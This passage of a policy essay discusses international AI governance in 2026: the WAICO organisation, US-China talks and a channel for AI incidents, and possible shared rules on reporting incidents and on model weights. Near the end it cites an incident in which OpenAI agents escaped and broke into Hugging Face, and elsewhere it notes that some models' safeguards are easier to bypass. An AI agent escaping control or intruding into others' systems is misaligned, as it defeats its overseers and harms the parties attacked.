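Supporters see WAICO mainly as a way for poorer countries to get AI and a say in how governments manage it. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as a response to the call of developing countries. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". In TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), an Asian diplomat gives a more practical reason for its appeal, saying that China has been helping Southeast Asian countries build their AI capacity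 and presents itself as speaking for those left behind.

WAICO has real appeal because it directly offers the capacity-building that governments ranked first before the UN's dialogue, while the AI Convention mostly imposes obligations.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 fears that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will spread China's approach to information, in which the state decides what people may see and human rights law has little influence. He argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO could do this without replacing any existing forum, by training officials and drafting standards until its methods seem normal. Even if he overstates the danger, democratic governments that share his concern are unlikely to accept a security standard that comes from WAICO alone.

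Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, doubts that it is best understood as a way to set norms. So far it looks to her like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She also says it could improve safety if members insisted on better testing, because Chinese developers might then make their models safer for everyone. Studies have found that the safeguards of some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western ones, and people in many countries now use these Chinese models because they are cheap and openly available.

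This is the best safety argument for the organisation. It depends on governments with few AI experts making demands of China, which supplies their models and training, so it would work better if China wanted the tests itself.

### What the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for all of 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

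Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups. He also said that China was willing to discuss safeguards because the United States was ahead. He told Reuters that Washington would put American values into AI rules and then take those rules to the world. Beijing could hardly present that to its own public as cooperation between equals.

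The first session of the new dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that week. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. But Xi called for safeguards during the visit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

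The visit nonetheless produced the year's most concrete result on AI. Both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled another session of the dialogue for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The American and Chinese statements on AI are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a name for the same technology. The difference does little harm in a press statement, but it would matter in a treaty.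 Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, so a developer could argue that a duty to report "SI incidents" did not yet apply to anything it had built.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent announced on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

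After three summits, the United States and China had a dialogue and an agreed channel for incidents. They had not agreed on a level of security or a way to check it, and nothing suggests that either government considers what they did agree on legally binding.

It may also prove fragile, because the AI dialogue is part of the machinery for trade talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The truce in their tariff dispute was due to expire in January 2027, although both leaders wanted to keep it. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal could test the relationship. A collapse of the trade talks might take the AI dialogue with it. (There is one advantage to the arrangement: trade officials meet often, and their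 leaders pay attention to the results.)

According to Fudan University's analysis, chip sales are the most easily verified test of sincerity in the talks. In May, by its account, the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any by the end of the month. China objected to conditions requiring the chips to pass through the United States for testing, partly because it feared tampering. China would have the same fear if an AI treaty required its data centres to install monitoring devices that Americans had helped design.

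### Whether both sides could adopt the same narrow rule

Stanford University's AI100 project, which reviews the state of AI every few years, concluded in November 2026 that international talks on AI safety had made no progress, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It faulted the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and doubted that leading countries would keep to any rules. It also found that rules to deal with AI's risks are possible only if these two countries cooperate.

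The AI Convention and WAICO are unlikely to merge, because the Convention is based on human rights and democracy, while WAICO puts more weight on national sovereignty. Governments could still adopt the same rule in both by putting identical wording into a protocol to the Convention and a decision of WAICO's Council. They could also use that wording in a direct agreement between Washington and Beijing.

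A few states already belong to both camps. Georgia has signed the AI Convention and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. These countries want chips, models and investment from both sides, so incompatible rules would hurt them, and they have a reason to argue for common ones. Neither has much influence over the United States or China.

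*AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper, argues that governments should start by cooperating in specific areas and build on practical results instead of first agreeing on broad principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. The documents come mostly from Western or worldwide organisations, so they are better evidence of what those bodies discuss than of what China would accept.

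Incident reporting is the most promising place to start, because both governments have already agreed to a channel for it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why they might use it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers without knowing whether it was an accident or an attack. A quick message from Washington explaining the accident, with enough technical detail for Beijing to verify it, could have stopped them from retaliating.

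The treaty that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident is a good precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion of 26 April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. By September, states on both sides of the Cold War had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. It entered into force in October, after three states had consented to be bound, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties. Governments could finish the convention in five months partly because it left reactor safety standards to other agreements.

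AI incidents are easier to hide than a radioactive cloud. If an agent escapes inside one company's network, or a thief copies a model's weights, no foreign sensor will detect it. Theft is especially awkward because the victim's government may suspect the government it is supposed to notify. A shared rule would therefore work best for incidents that other countries are likely to notice anyway, such as an agent attacking computers abroad. The rule would need to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and list the facts a government must report. The two governments did none of this when they announced their channel.

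Bessent's idea of keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals would do more for security, but the two sides would find it much harder to draft as a rule. China promotes models whose weights anyone can download, including the groups Bessent wants to stop, and encouraging open-source AI is one of WAICO's functions. American companies also publish some models, though their most capable ones are usually closed. A common rule would have to set a level of dangerous capability above which no developer could publish a model. China would give up more under this rule, because open models are an important part of how it competes with more expensive American ones.

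The two governments also disagree about what counts as taking a model. In a memorandum, the White House accuses organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems by training their own models on the answers American ones give. This does not require stealing weights. Beijing might see a rule that covered distillation as protection for American companies in the name of security, while Washington would complain that a rule without it ignored the copying it worries about most. Negotiators could leave distillation to the trade talks and agree only on weights, which would weaken the rule but make agreement possible.

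Rival powers have agreed on a security treaty before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the article on inspections left blank. By July 1968 they had completed that article and opened the treaty for other states to sign. But the limits they agreed on applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a rule on frontier AI would first affect American and Chinese companies.
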